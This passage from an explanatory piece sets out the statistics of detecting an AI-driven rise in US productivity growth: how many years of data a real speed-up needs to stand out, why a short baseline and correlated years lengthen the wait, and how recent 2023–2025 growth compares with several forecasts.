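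A proper test would rank industries by their use of AI in 2023 and compare how much their growth changed afterwards. Suppose there are 60 industries and the standard deviation of the changes is 3 points. The standard error of the difference between the top and bottom halves is then about 0.8 points (3 × √(1/30 + 1/30)), so a gap of less than about 1.5 points could easily be due to chance. The gap in Stiroh's data was 1.2 points. Several more years of data would reduce the random variation and allow economists to detect a smaller gap.

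### How many years a real speed-up takes to stand out

National productivity growth varies a lot from year to year. In FRED's annual data for 1987–2024, its standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, is 1.45 percentage points, or 1.24 without the pandemic years of 2020–2022. A reasonable round figure is 1.3.

If the years are independent of one another, the average over N years has a standard error of 1.3/√N. Economists usually take a change seriously when it is at least two standard errors from zero, because chance alone produces one that large only about 5% of the time. For an increase of g points a year, this gives

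years needed = (2 × 1.3 / g)².

The formula assumes that the forecaster knows exactly how fast productivity would have grown without AI. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate this from earlier years, when growth also varied randomly. The last column uses the 12 years from 2007 to 2019 as the baseline.

| Extra growth, points a year | Example | Years needed if the baseline is known | Years needed with a 12-year baseline |
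|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | Merali's forecast | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1.0 | Low end of Anthropic's January 2026 forecast | 7 | 15 |
| 0.5 | What executives expect | 27 | Never |
| 0.07 | Acemoglu's forecast | 1,400 | Never |

With a 12-year baseline, even unlimited later data could not reliably reveal an increase of less than about 0.75 points a year, because the uncertainty about the earlier period would remain. A longer baseline would reduce that uncertainty, but it would include years when the economy was less like today's.

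The waiting times in the table are also optimistic because, after that many years, a true increase would pass the test only about half the time. Luck is as likely to reduce the measured growth as to raise it. An 80% chance of passing takes about twice as long, which with a known baseline means about four years for an increase of 1.8 points and 54 years for one of 0.5 points.

The business cycle makes the wait longer still. Growth in one year is correlated with growth in the next, at about 0.25 in the FRED data, so a second fast year adds less information than the formula assumes. Allowing for this raises the wait from two years to three for an increase of 1.8 points, and from 27 years to about 45 for an increase of 0.5 points.

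The simple two-year test for a new era of growth would have given a false positive after the 2008 financial crisis. Output per hour had grown by about 1.6% a year between 2004 and 2008. It then grew by 4.4% in 2009 and 3.3% in 2010, because firms cut hours faster than output and were slow to hire again. The average for those two years was 2.2 percentage points above the earlier rate, enough to pass the test. Over the next four years, productivity grew by less than 0.6% a year.

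Recent growth does not even reach that standard. Growth averaged 2.5% a year in 2023–2025, one point above the 1.5% average for 2007–2019. With only three years of data and a 12-year baseline, the standard error is about 0.84 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from −0.7 to +2.7 points. That range includes both no increase and the 1.8-point increase that the 20% forecast requires.

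One year of fast productivity growth slightly raises the odds that the underlying trend is faster. Suppose that trend is either 1.5% a year, as before the pandemic, or 3.3%, which adds the full 1.8 points. A year like 2024, with growth of 3.0%, is about 1.9 times as likely if the trend is 3.3%. A forecaster who had given the faster trend a 10% chance would raise that to about 17% on that year alone. The year would not show that AI was the cause, because a boom unrelated to AI could produce the same figure.

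Merali's ten-year forecast period began in December 2025, so 2026 is the first real test of the forecast. The latest figure for productivity growth, 2.4% over the year to the third quarter, is halfway between the 1.5% and 3.3% trends. On these assumptions, it is equally likely under either trend, so it doesn't change the odds.
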